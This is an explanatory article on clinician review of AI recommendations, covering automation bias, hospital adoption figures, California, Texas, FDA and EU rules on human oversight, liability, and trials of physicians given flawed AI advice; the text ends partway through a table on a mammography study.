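# Clinician Review of AI Recommendations and the Training It Requires

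## What clinicians are asked to review

In clinician review of AI recommendations, a doctor, nurse or other health professional checks the output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system before acting on it. An AI recommendation suggests a diagnosis, test, treatment, priority or risk level for a particular patient. Health services treat the review as a safeguard, and some laws require it. Patients seem to count on it too. *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) reports on a West Health-Gallup survey of 5,330 US adults. In the survey, 56% were comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions if their doctor could overrule it, and only 9% wanted AI to make medical decisions without a doctor's review.

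These recommendations come from clinical decision support systems, which are programs that produce a prediction, classification or recommendation to inform a clinician's decision about a patient. *MDEF-AI* (Karraz and Shahin, 2026) traces these systems back to the rule-based expert systems of the 1970s, whose logic a clinician could follow step by step. Current AI systems rely on statistical patterns that are often hard to inspect this way, so a clinician who doubts a recommendation usually has to check it against the patient instead of looking up the rule, as was possible with older alerts.

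### The kinds of output

In radiology, the software usually marks the image. A program for chest X-rays might draw a box around a suspected lung nodule, a small spot that may be an early cancer, and the radiologist decides whether the patient needs a follow-up CT scan. If the program finds nothing, it leaves the image unmarked. That result also needs checking, though this is easy to forget.

Risk scores and alerts come from software that monitors the patient's record. A typical model estimates the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts the ward when the estimate crosses a threshold. *Deciding with the machine*, an article on nursing judgment, describes a nurse who receives a third sepsis alert in one night for patients who seem stable on examination. After weeks of false alarms, the nurse dismisses the alert by reflex.

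A large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text to answer questions and write prose, can supply a diagnosis or a whole treatment plan. *Black Box Warning*, an article on infectious disease consultation, describes how such a plan could start HIV drugs too early in a patient who also has a cryptococcal (fungal) infection. The drugs are standard HIV treatment and only their timing is wrong, so a reviewer who checked each drug but not the sequence would approve the plan.

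AI systems also draft documents. Some record a consultation and write the clinical note (ambient documentation), and others draft replies to patients' messages. A draft that includes a diagnosis or advice to wait contains a recommendation, even if it doesn't look like one. The main concern in *Clinical Domain*, a guide to AI for academic medical centres, is that drafts leave things out, such as a drug allergy the patient mentioned in passing. The note still reads as complete, so nothing on the page prompts the clinician to look for what is missing.

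### How widely hospitals and clinicians use them

*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) gives the most detailed recent count of AI use in US hospitals. It draws on 2,203 hospitals' responses to a survey that the American Hospital Association ran from April to October 2025. When the results are weighted to represent the country, 81% of hospitals used some form of AI. Generative AI, which produces new text, was used by 77%, up from 32% in 2024.

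| Use of AI | Output the clinician sees | Share of US hospitals, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing notes from recorded consultations | Drafted note | 73% |
| Predicting inpatients' risks or course | Risk score or alert | 70% |
| Identifying high-risk outpatients | Risk score or alert | 59% |
| Helping to interpret medical images | Marks on an image | 55% |
| Clinical decision support in general | Various | 54% |
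| Writing patient-portal messages | Drafted message | 42% |
| Recommending treatments | Suggested treatment | 41% |
| Writing discharge summaries | Drafted document | 34% |

These figures from Richwine and colleagues count hospitals, and a hospital can have a tool that few of its clinicians use. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,692 physicians in January and February. Of those who answered the question, 72% reported at least one use of AI in their practice, but only 17% used it to assist diagnosis. The most common use was summarizing research and standards of care, at 39%.

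Other surveys show heavier use, partly because their questions are broader. Thompson reported that 89% of the 1,007 clinicians in the West Health-Gallup survey had used AI for work in the past year. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) covers a November survey by Doximity, which sells software to physicians. More than half of respondents said they used AI daily.

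Clinicians, rather than hospitals, initiate much of this use. OpenEvidence, an AI platform that answers clinical questions, had 355 active users in January 2024 and 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. About half of the queries (51.9%) concerned clinical decisions. The study used the company's own data, and three of its authors work for the company, according to TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* Li Zheng, who led a survey of 5,000 Chinese doctors, said in City News Service's *Rx for Medical AI* that doctors in China can also consult a chatbot with almost no barrier, while a tool inside the hospital's systems has to pass validation and management procedures. A hospital that counts only the tools it has bought will therefore underestimate how many AI recommendations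 its staff receive.

### One X-ray with a missed nodule

Karraz and Shahin imagine a radiology department whose chest X-ray software has a sensitivity of 95% for lung nodules, meaning that it flags 95% of the X-rays with a nodule. Its specificity is the share of X-rays without a nodule that it leaves unflagged.

Suppose the specificity is 90%, and that 20 of the next 1,000 X-rays show a nodule. The software flags 19 of the 20 and misses one. It also flags 98 of the 980 clear X-rays. About one in six of the 117 flagged images shows a nodule, compared with one of the 883 unflagged images. Dismissing a flag is therefore usually right, and trusting an unflagged result is almost always right, but either habit can lead the radiologist to miss a nodule.

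Real products vary widely around these invented figures. *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?* compared three programs with human first readers on health-screening X-rays. The programs detected more suspected cancers but produced 0.065 to 0.147 false marks per examination, compared with 0.002 for the humans. Sensitivity also depends on what counts as a finding. In *The Stockholm Pilot study for Lung cancer Screening (Stockholm PLUS)*, software that read 990 CT scans missed or under-graded 29 lesions, for a sensitivity of 86%. The researchers reclassified all 29 as negative under newer criteria, and none was among the cancers treated by then.

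If the software misses a visible nodule, the radiologist may look less closely at the unmarked image and report a clear chest. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output without enough scrutiny, even when other available information contradicts it. Human-factors researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence of it in AI-assisted medical diagnosis.

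A radiologist who misses a problem because the software did not flag it has made an omission error. Ordering a needless CT scan because the software boxed a harmless shadow would be a commission error, which means acting on a wrong recommendation. Omission errors are harder to trace. Karraz and Shahin point out that the incident record would show the radiologist's oversight and no sign of the AI system, which had flagged nothing. They hypothesize that clinicians take the absence of a flag as active reassurance, but they have not tested this. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an earlier experiment, lends the idea some support. Its participants overlooked more prescribing errors when the software failed to raise an alert than when they had no software.

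Anchoring occurs when the first figure or suggestion a person sees, whatever its source, pulls their final judgment toward it. A colleague's note reading "chest clear" could have influenced the radiologist in the same way. Removing the AI label from a suggestion would therefore not reduce anchoring, but changing the order in which the radiologist sees information might.

An override is a clinician's decision to reject or change an AI recommendation, as when a radiologist reports the nodule despite the blank result. A wrongful override rejects a correct recommendation, such as one of the 19 true flags. *The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer* uses the term algorithm aversion for a general tendency to reject AI advice even when it is right. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means accepting correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. The number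 of overrides is a poor measure of appropriate reliance. In this example, a perfect radiologist would reject 98 of the 117 flags, or 84%, but a careless one could reject the same percentage while dismissing some of the true flags.

Researchers need to know the right answer to tell good overrides from bad ones. Many therefore run vignette studies, which give clinicians descriptions of invented or past patients with a known answer and record what they decide. The method also works with images. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) had six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, once without AI results and three times with sham ones. The researchers made the AI result wrong for 12 of the X-rays, with eight false alarms and four misses. Experiments of this kind show that reviewers often miss AI errors,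 though no patient's care depends on their answers.

### Before, during or after the clinician's own opinion

The radiologist may open an X-ray that already shows the AI's boxes, and so see the AI output before forming an opinion. This approach is attractive because it is fast. At Ruijin Hospital in China, AI analyses many pathology cases overnight, and a pathologist there told City News Service that the initial review can now take one or two minutes. The drawback is that nobody knows what the pathologist would have concluded without the AI.

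In other settings, the clinician receives the AI's output while still assessing the case. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* describes a hypothetical case in which a junior doctor in a busy emergency department examines a patient with chest pain, collects the blood tests and heart tracing, and then consults an AI system for a diagnosis. The doctor may already suspect a diagnosis but has not committed to one.

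The radiologist can also read the image first and see the AI result afterwards, as a second reading. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* evaluated this arrangement for catching findings that radiologists had missed. The radiologist forms an independent opinion but can still abandon it after seeing the AI result. *Artificial intelligence-supported lung cancer detection by multi-institutional readers with multi-vendor chest radiographs* compared readers' decisions before and after they saw the software's output. It documents a physician who correctly identified a cancer, then withdrew the finding because the software had not marked it.

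### Deciding with help and signing off

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes a change in the clinician's role from decision-maker to reviewer, the "final filter" for outputs that someone or something else produced. It compares this change to the arrival of autopilot in the 1970s and 1980s, when pilots went from flying the aircraft to monitoring it and some lost manual flying skill.

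A clinician can use an AI output as one piece of evidence in forming a view of the patient, or can simply sign off on it. The paperwork can be identical in both cases. The difference is whether the clinician would have decided differently if the output had been wrong, which is hard to see from outside. Speed is a rough clue. *Clinical Domain* says that a clinician who approves an AI-drafted note in under sixty seconds almost certainly has not reviewed it.

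Software can make it less convenient to sign off on an AI draft. At UC San Diego Health, a clinician who receives an AI-drafted reply to a patient can edit the draft or start a blank reply, but has no button to send the draft immediately, according to HealthITAnalytics' *Will clinicians become dependent on artificial intelligence tools*. A clinician therefore has to handle every message, but could still send it without comparing it with the patient's record.

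### Four conditions of a meaningful review

A meaningful review is one by someone with the knowledge, information, time and authority to detect a wrong recommendation and change it. *Proposed Policy Positions*, from the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), similarly hold that a clinician's check of the output is not enough unless the clinician has relevant expertise, understands the tool and has the power to act.

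A reviewer first needs to know the subject, because someone who could not judge the case unaided has nothing to compare the output with. A doctor who cannot read chest X-rays will not find a nodule the AI missed, however careful the review. This problem is common. TechTarget reported that about 70% of surgeons' queries to OpenEvidence concerned non-surgical topics. Clinicians naturally seek help on the topics they know least, where they are also least able to spot a bad answer.

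How much the reviewer must know about the software is less settled. AMIA notes that clinicians train for years in medicine, not computation, and quotes a warning that it is unrealistic to expect them to understand algorithms fully. AHRQ asks only that they have informed expectations about when a tool is reliable, without technical expertise. That standard seems more workable. A radiologist doesn't need to know how the software calculates its result, but should know that its detection rate drops sharply for faint lesions, as *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?* found for all three programs.

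The reviewer also needs information about the tool and the patient. AHRQ suggests asking about the tool's documented accuracy, the populations on which its makers validated it, and the situations in which it performs worse. Because a reviewer cannot find an omitted allergy by rereading the tool's note, they also need a source of patient information other than the output, such as the X-ray that a report describes or the history of a patient given a risk score.

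Clinicians need time to check AI recommendations, and time pressure is one of the conditions under which people rely on automation most. AHRQ acknowledges a trade-off between saving time and reviewing carefully. Hospitals often buy AI tools to reduce clinicians' workload, and clinicians may achieve that reduction by reviewing less carefully. If a department schedules its radiologists on the assumption that AI has halved their reading time, it has in effect limited how thoroughly they can review the AI's output.

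If a reviewer detects a mistake but has no authority to act on it, the patient will still receive the wrong care. The junior doctor in the emergency department may notice that the AI diagnosis does not fit, yet follow it if disagreeing requires a senior colleague's permission and agreeing does not. Reviewers also need the authority to call for help when the system has raised no alert, and they need to know they have it. *Deciding with the machine* describes a newly qualified professional who delays reporting a patient's subtle decline because the system "did not flag anything".

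## What the law requires of clinicians and employers

A clinician's legal duty to a patient stays the same when an AI system makes a suggestion. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) explains that only a licensed person may practise medicine in California, so an AI system may not diagnose or treat patients there. Physicians may use AI as a tool if they meet the standard of care, meaning the skill, knowledge and care that reasonably careful physicians would use in similar circumstances. A court or licensing board can therefore fault a radiologist for following a wrong AI result or dismissing a correct one if a careful colleague would have acted differently.

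Newer laws add duties specific to AI. These duties fall variously on the clinician, the developer, and the deployer, which is the organisation that puts the AI system into use, such as a hospital or clinic. Some laws require a clinician to review the output, while others require only that the clinician remain free to disagree with it.

### California's duty to preserve judgment

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Assembly Bill (AB) 1979 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Whenever a clinical decision support system informs a patient's care, the health facility, clinic or physician's office must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" (final text reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1979*, 2026).

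This duty falls on the organisation and concerns what the clinician is able to do. The text does not expressly require review of each recommendation. Summaries sometimes make the law sound stricter. *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes a duty to ensure that a provider "exercises" independent judgment, which would mean that the provider has to use the ability as well as have it.

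An earlier version of the bill went further. The April text, as the Medical Board of California summarized it, barred any clinical decision based solely on the output of a decision support system and required a licensed professional to exercise independent judgment when "reviewing and approving" a decision based on that output. According to the successive digests in CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026), lawmakers first changed "exercises" independent judgment to "retains the ability to exercise" it. A later amendment dropped the ban on decisions based solely on AI, removed the words about reviewing and approving, and reduced the duty to taking reasonable steps. The California Hospital Association, which had opposed the bill unless it was amended, ended up neutral, according to its *Bill Tracker* (2026).

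If nurses on a ward started sepsis treatment whenever the software raised an alert, without assessing the patient, the April text would have prohibited the practice. Under the final text, the hospital could defend it by saying that its nurses were always free to decide otherwise.

That reply has limits, because AB 1979 also prohibits a facility from using AI to "independently perform" any clinical function that the law reserves to a licensed professional. A facility whose software ordered treatment with no clinician involved would probably break this rule. The text does not settle whether a facility also breaks it when a clinician approves every recommendation unread, since a licensed person has nominally performed the function but the software has in practice made the decision. AB 1979 separately prohibits facilities from using AI to direct or instruct unlicensed staff in work that requires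 a licence. For example, a clinic could not have an unlicensed assistant adjust a patient's medication on an AI system's instructions.

AB 1979 does not define "reasonable steps", but the four conditions of a meaningful review suggest what a regulator might look for. A hospital that forbids overrides, or requires a senior colleague's permission for them, plainly restricts its clinicians' ability to use their own judgment. A hospital that gives a radiologist twenty seconds per image arguably does so too, even if its written policy allows clinicians to override freely.

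The law exempts automated documentation and communication that does not involve professional judgment, such as appointment reminders and notices that a record has changed. A drafted reply that advises a patient to wait a week before coming in does involve professional judgment, so the exemption may not cover everything a hospital's messaging software produces.

The section places its main duty on organisations, but its enforcement provisions deal mostly with individual licence holders. A physician who violates the section answers to the state's medical boards, and a licensing board can seek an injunction if the violation amounts to practising without a licence. The section sets no fine of its own. It also names no regulator for a hospital that fails to take reasonable steps, though it leaves the existing powers of enforcement agencies intact.

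### Bias checks and messages to patients

Senate Bill (SB) 503, which Newsom signed on the same day, also takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers and deployers to make reasonable efforts to identify decision support systems with a known or reasonably foreseeable risk of "biased impacts" (GovBuddy, *SB 503*, 2026). These include poorer access, care or outcomes that affect people because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex.

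Once a developer or deployer has identified such a system, the developer has to reduce the risk and give the deployer documents covering the system's intended uses and known risks, the types of data used to train it, how the developer tested its performance, and how to use and monitor it. The deployer has to monitor the system regularly and take "reasonable and proportionate" steps against bias. A hospital that builds a system for its own use counts as both developer and deployer, but does not have to write the documents if it already has the information.

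These documents contain much of what a reviewer needs to know about a tool. If a sepsis model performed worse in patients from one ethnic group, a nurse who knew that would rely less on the absence of an alert for those patients. SB 503 requires the developer to give the documents to the hospital but does not require the hospital to pass them to the nurse.

An older law gives hospitals a reason to have clinicians review AI-written messages. The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) covers messages about a patient's clinical information that a facility produces with generative AI. Each message must carry a disclaimer that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human. According to the official digest of SB 503, a message is exempt if a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed it.

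Review therefore replaces the disclosure that would alert a patient to be cautious. Without that disclosure, the patient may have no sign that AI wrote the message and depends on the clinician to have caught any mistake. The exemption requires the provider to have read and reviewed the message, so clicking "approve" should not be enough. The patient cannot tell whether the provider did more than that, and a hospital relying on the exemption would be wise to keep some evidence of the review.

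### What AB 2575 would have added

A clinician who is free to disagree with an AI system may still fear the consequences of doing so. AB 2575, which Assembly Member Liz Ortega introduced in February 2026, was meant to address that fear, but Governor Newsom vetoed it on 30 September, so it is not law. The California State Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) lists the California Nurses Association and the California Federation of Labor Unions as the bill's sponsors.

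Lawmakers changed the bill several times, and accounts of it often mix the versions. LegiScan's *CA AB2575* (2026) contains the June text, and GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026) contains the text that passed.

| Subject | Text of 18 June 2026 | Text that passed in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information about AI tools | Staff could request a list of tools and details of each | No provision |
| Retaliation for overriding or relying on AI | Banned; staff could complain to the Labor Commissioner | Banned; the Commissioner could also investigate, issue citations and sue |
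| Blaming a clinician's failure to override | Barred as a superseding cause | Barred as a superseding cause, except in malpractice suits against individual clinicians |

#### The right to information

Under the June text, anyone who used a decision support system or saw its outputs could have asked the employer for a list of all such systems used in patient care and a summary of each one. Each summary would have covered the system's intended patients and users, its known risks and limitations, how it generates outputs, the data or research behind it, and how well it performed in validation. Employers would have had to tell staff about the right to request the list when hiring them and every year afterwards.

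An earlier, stricter draft would have required employers to provide the information without being asked, at least 90 days before putting a new system into use, along with a notice that staff could override the system's output. According to the digests at CalMatters (2026), lawmakers first narrowed this duty to providing information on request, then deleted it in the second half of August. Commentary that blames the veto for the loss of this right is mistaken, because the bill no longer contained it when it reached the governor.

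#### The ban on retaliation

The version that passed barred an employer from retaliating against a worker in direct patient care "based solely on" the worker's overriding or relying on an AI output. Protecting reliance as well as overrides was sensible, because if the law had protected only overrides, a nurse worried about discipline would have had a reason to reject even correct recommendations.

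Under the bill, workers would still have had to meet the standard of care, stay within their scope of practice and follow the employer's written procedures, except for any policy that required them to accept an AI output, defer to it or refrain from overriding it. For example, a hospital could have required nurses to reassess every patient with a sepsis alert, but not to treat every such patient for sepsis.

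#### The bar on blaming the clinician

A superseding cause is a later event that breaks the link between a defendant's conduct and the harm, so that the defendant owes nothing. Suppose chest X-ray software misses a nodule, the radiologist misses it too, and the patient sues the developer. The developer could argue that the radiologist's failure to correct the result was a superseding cause. AB 2575 would have barred developers and deployers from using this defence.

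In California, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still try to put all the blame on the person who reviewed the AI's output.

The bill would not have shielded clinicians from blame altogether. Defendants could still have presented evidence that others were partly at fault and that they had taken reasonable precautions, such as giving clear warnings about the system's limitations. A jury could have found both the developer and the radiologist at fault and divided responsibility between them. The bar also would not have applied to malpractice suits against individual clinicians.

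### The dispute over AB 2575

The nurses' union argued that its members already catch errors before they reach patients and need protection to keep doing so. In National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*, Sandy Reding, president of the California Nurses Association, called nurses "the last line of defense" and said employers want machines to overrule nurses and nurses to stay quiet about it. The union also said the bill would stop companies from scapegoating the health worker who used the AI tool.

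Its statement includes no figures on how often employers punish nurses for overriding AI, so it is unclear how common this is. But nurses can fear being punished even if they have never seen it happen to a colleague.

A coalition of hospitals, physicians' groups, health plans and life sciences companies opposed the bill. Its 18 August letter to the Senate, the California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), argued that the bill would give workers "unrestrained authority" to override AI without supervision. The coalition also said that employers would be liable if they used peer review or discipline to address a clinician's error, and could no longer protect patients from bad overrides.

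This objection seems overstated. The retaliation ban covered only action based solely on the override or reliance, and both the June and final texts preserved the duty to meet the standard of care. A hospital could still have disciplined a nurse who dismissed an alert without looking at the patient. The coalition's concern about wrongful overrides was better founded, since they can harm patients as much as uncritical acceptance can.

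In its letter, the coalition objected to the paperwork on more practical grounds. It said that the disclosure duties assumed every tool was a modern AI model, so hospitals would have to fill in categories that made no sense for older software, and that compliance costs would fall hardest on hospitals serving poor communities. Lawmakers removed those duties within days. The coalition also assured senators that health professionals "retain full oversight and responsibility" for care. If so, the case for giving them information about the tools is stronger, since they would be answering for errors they had little means of anticipating.

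The bill nearly failed before it reached the governor. On 28 August, senators voted 18 to 10 in favor, with 12 not voting, but the bill needed 21 votes to pass. According to LegiScan, the Senate refused passage and then unanimously agreed to reconsider. The bill passed three days later.

According to Holland & Knight, Newsom vetoed the bill because he considered the "solely based on" standard impractical as a test of evidence and thought the Labor Commissioner, who enforces employment law, lacked the medical expertise to judge clinical standards.

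Both reasons have some force. A nurse might dismiss a sepsis alert and be suspended by the hospital after the patient deteriorates. The nurse might say the suspension was for the override, while the hospital says it was for failing to reassess the patient. If the failure to reassess played any real part, the suspension was not based solely on the override, and the nurse would lose. To find out whether the hospital's reason was genuine, the commissioner would have to consider whether the nurse's assessment was adequate. The bill expressly did not require the commissioner to reach a final decision on such questions, which only partly eases the difficulty. A future bill might have a clinical panel advise the commissioner.

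The physician Azra Bihorac points out in Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) that the veto message does not discuss the superseding-cause provision, so nobody can tell whether the governor objected to it. Bihorac also observes that keeping judgment with the clinician leaves open what happens when using that judgment means resisting a system that the institution has bought and encouraged everyone to use.

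Another new law, SB 947, may help in a narrow set of cases. It takes effect on 1 July 2027 and governs software that scores or classifies employees. Holland & Knight explains that an employer may not discipline or dismiss someone based on the software's output alone, and that a human must corroborate the decision with other evidence. If a hospital used such software to rank nurses by how often they overrode AI recommendations, it could not dismiss a nurse based on the ranking alone. The law would not stop a manager from reaching the same decision without software.

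Newsom also vetoed SB 903, which would have required licensed professionals to review and approve AI-generated diagnoses, treatment plans and triage decisions in psychotherapy. Opponents said clinicians would have to keep signing off on even routine AI activity, according to National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy* (2026). Bihorac reports that Newsom objected in his message to the requirement for direct approval of routine screening results, among other restrictions. A legal duty to approve everything can defeat its purpose, because clinicians who must sign hundreds of routine outputs have less time for the few that need thought.

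### Texas requires the review itself

Texas places the duty of review on the individual practitioner. SB 1188, in force since September 2025, added a section on AI to the state's Health and Safety Code. The section allows a practitioner to use AI for diagnostic purposes, including recommendations on diagnosis or treatment based on the patient's medical record, on three conditions. No other law may prohibit the use, and the practitioner must act within the scope of their licence and review all records created with AI in line with the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records.

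The Texas wording is stricter than California's, since a practitioner who never looks at the AI-generated record has broken the law even if they were free to review it. But the duty applies to records, and record-keeping standards mainly concern whether an entry is accurate and complete. A physician could confirm that an AI-drafted note matches the consultation without questioning the diagnosis in it, so any duty to question the diagnosis has to come from the general standard of care.

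Texas practitioners must also tell patients that they use AI for diagnostic purposes, even if a clinician has reviewed the output. California's rule on messages exempts reviewed output.

### When US device rules depend on independent review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Federal law exempts decision support software from device regulation if it meets four conditions:

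- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It enables the professional to independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software.

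In its guidance on clinical decision support software, revised in January 2026, the FDA explains how it interprets these conditions. For the last one, the agency looks for a plain-language account of the software's purpose, the patients it is meant for, the information it uses, how it reaches a recommendation and what evidence supports it. The clinician should also be able to see which patient information the recommendation used and whether any was missing. The FDA has treated urgency as a reason to deny the exemption, since a clinician who must act within minutes has little chance to examine the basis for a recommendation.

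The January revision also relaxed the rule on software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options. Such software previously generally counted as a device. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements against it where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

Chest X-ray software remains a device even if it explains its results well, because it analyses images. A program that suggests antibiotics from the patient's record could qualify for the exemption if it shows the test results and guideline behind each suggestion. This condition is harder for an LLM to meet because it can write a convincing explanation that does not reflect how it arrived at the answer. A clinician who reads only that explanation has not reviewed the actual basis for the answer.

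Exempt software has not gone through FDA review as a device. The FDA exempts it on the assumption that clinicians will check its recommendations, but the rule governs the software's design and does not require clinicians to do so. If they skip the check, the hospital is using the software without a safeguard that the FDA counted on.

### The European Union names automation bias

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if an independent body must assess the device before it is sold. Much diagnostic software meets this definition.

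Under the article, the people overseeing a system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand its capabilities and limitations, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article uses the term "automation bias" and mentions this danger particularly for systems that provide recommendations for people to act on, which describes almost every system a clinician reviews.

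Laws rarely name a psychological failing of the reviewer, as the Act does. This is useful because the Act recognizes that a human reviewer may defer to the machine, so a developer cannot assume that adding one makes a system safe. Awareness is a modest goal, however, because a radiologist can know all about automation bias and still look less closely at an unmarked X-ray.

Article 14 mainly binds developers, who build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. Article 26 covers the deployer's duties, including whom a hospital may assign to oversight.

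These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. They were originally due to apply from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 August 2028 at the latest for AI in medical devices and other regulated products. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 has since amended the Act's timetable, and the binding date is in the amended Article 113. Until then, European hospitals remain subject to medical device law and their own countries' rules on professional negligence.

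### Who is liable when a reviewed recommendation harms a patient

Suppose again that the X-ray software leaves a nodule unmarked, the radiologist reports a clear chest, and the patient's cancer goes untreated for a year. In the United States the patient could sue the radiologist, the hospital and the developer, and would have to prove something different against each.

To hold the radiologist liable, the patient would have to show that a reasonably careful radiologist would have seen the nodule. The software's failure to flag it is relevant, but does not excuse the radiologist from reading the image. If the nodule was so faint that most careful radiologists would have missed it, the claim may fail even though the review did not protect the patient.

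The hospital is usually liable for its employees' negligence. It may also be at fault itself, for example if it bought software unsuited to its patients, ignored reports of missed nodules or scheduled too little time for each image. To prove this, a patient needs evidence about management decisions, which is harder to obtain than the X-ray and the report.

The developer may be liable for negligence or for a defective product. A single missed nodule would not prove a defect, since no one expects software with 95% sensitivity to find every nodule. The patient would have a better case if the developer had overstated that figure or failed to disclose that the software performs poorly on faint lesions.

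Because AB 2575 did not become law, a hospital or developer in California can still argue that the radiologist's failure to correct the software was a superseding cause of the patient's harm. The argument may fail, because courts generally reserve this defence for later events that were extraordinary or hard to foresee, and a reviewer's failure to notice an AI error is neither. To show that such failures are foreseeable, the patient's lawyers could cite research on automation bias or the EU law that addresses it. But the patient would still have to contest the point in court, and the hospital or developer would have a strong incentive to blame the radiologist, its co-defendant.

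The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product. Member states must apply it to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A patient harmed by defective software can then claim against the manufacturer without proving negligence, but must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. The clinician's liability still depends on national law.

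The clinician is the easiest of the three to blame, because their name is on the report and the standard for judging their work is well established. An employer that requires review but doesn't give clinicians the time or information to do it properly exposes them to liability for mistakes it helped cause. How fair that is depends partly on how many AI errors a competent reviewer can be expected to catch.

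## How often reviewers miss AI errors

Experiments have found widely different rates at which competent reviewers catch AI errors. Clinicians went along with wrong AI output in anywhere from fewer than 1% of their judgments to most of them, depending on the study and on what the researchers counted.

### Planted errors in a chatbot's advice

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran a randomized trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025 and published it in *NEJM AI* in 2026. The preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, describes 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources.

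Half of the physicians received the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. The trial record, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning* (ClinicalTrials.Veeva), describes these as subtle but clinically significant errors that trained doctors should be able to identify.

In *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), three physicians scored the answers without knowing which advice each participant had received. Participants earned points for plausible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, their leading diagnosis and sensible next steps. Those given unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points, with a plausible range of 8.3 to 19.7. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5%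 of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These averages understate the effect of a single flawed recommendation, because half of the second group's recommendations were sound. If that group matched the other's 90.5% accuracy on leading diagnoses in the three sound cases, it must have been right in only about 62% of the flawed cases to average 76.1% overall. A planted error would then have raised the share of wrong diagnoses from about one in ten to nearly four in ten. This estimate is rough because a physician who spotted one error may then have distrusted sound advice in the next case. Some physicians may also never have seen the errors, since NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

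Both groups in the trial had AI advice, so it shows that flawed advice leads to worse diagnoses than sound advice, but not that flawed advice is worse than none. A physician who recognized a planted error, discarded the recommendation and worked out the case alone would have reviewed the advice perfectly, but could still score lower than a colleague who had received the right answer. Some of the 14-point difference may therefore come from the group given flawed advice missing out on useful help, rather than from the flawed advice doing harm.

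An earlier trial by the same team suggests that this part could be large. LUMS, the Lahore university where Qazi works, reports that physicians with the same 20 hours of training averaged 71% with GPT-4o and 43% with only conventional online resources. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a similar format, with 75 minutes for up to six cases. If the physicians in the later trial would have scored anywhere near 43% without a chatbot, even those given flawed advice did better than they would have without it. The cases and participants may have differed too much for a direct comparison, but the earlier result is a good reason not to conclude that the chatbot left doctors worse off.

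Laura Zwaan, Adam Rodman and Taro Shimizu raised a different objection, that wrong information from any source has this effect, including a colleague's mistaken note. The trial had no group that received the same errors from a human source, so it cannot show that physicians followed the advice because it came from a machine, as the term "automation bias" implies. A more direct test is to vary the stated source of the advice, as other experiments have done.

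The objection seems right about what the trial can prove, but it matters less for patient safety. A hospital that introduces a chatbot gives its doctors another source of advice that is sometimes wrong, and they can consult it on every case. The objection matters more for choosing a remedy. If a colleague could have misled the doctors just as easily, the problem is trust in advice generally, and warnings about machines would be too narrow.

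The trial also had no untrained group, as *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, so it shows that trained physicians still followed flawed advice but not whether the training helped. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) have since tested another remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

### Radiologists and a simulated AI

An earlier experiment found a much larger effect. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had actually chosen the suggestions. Each was a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing breast findings and deciding what to do next. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

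| Radiologists' experience | Number of radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was correct | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
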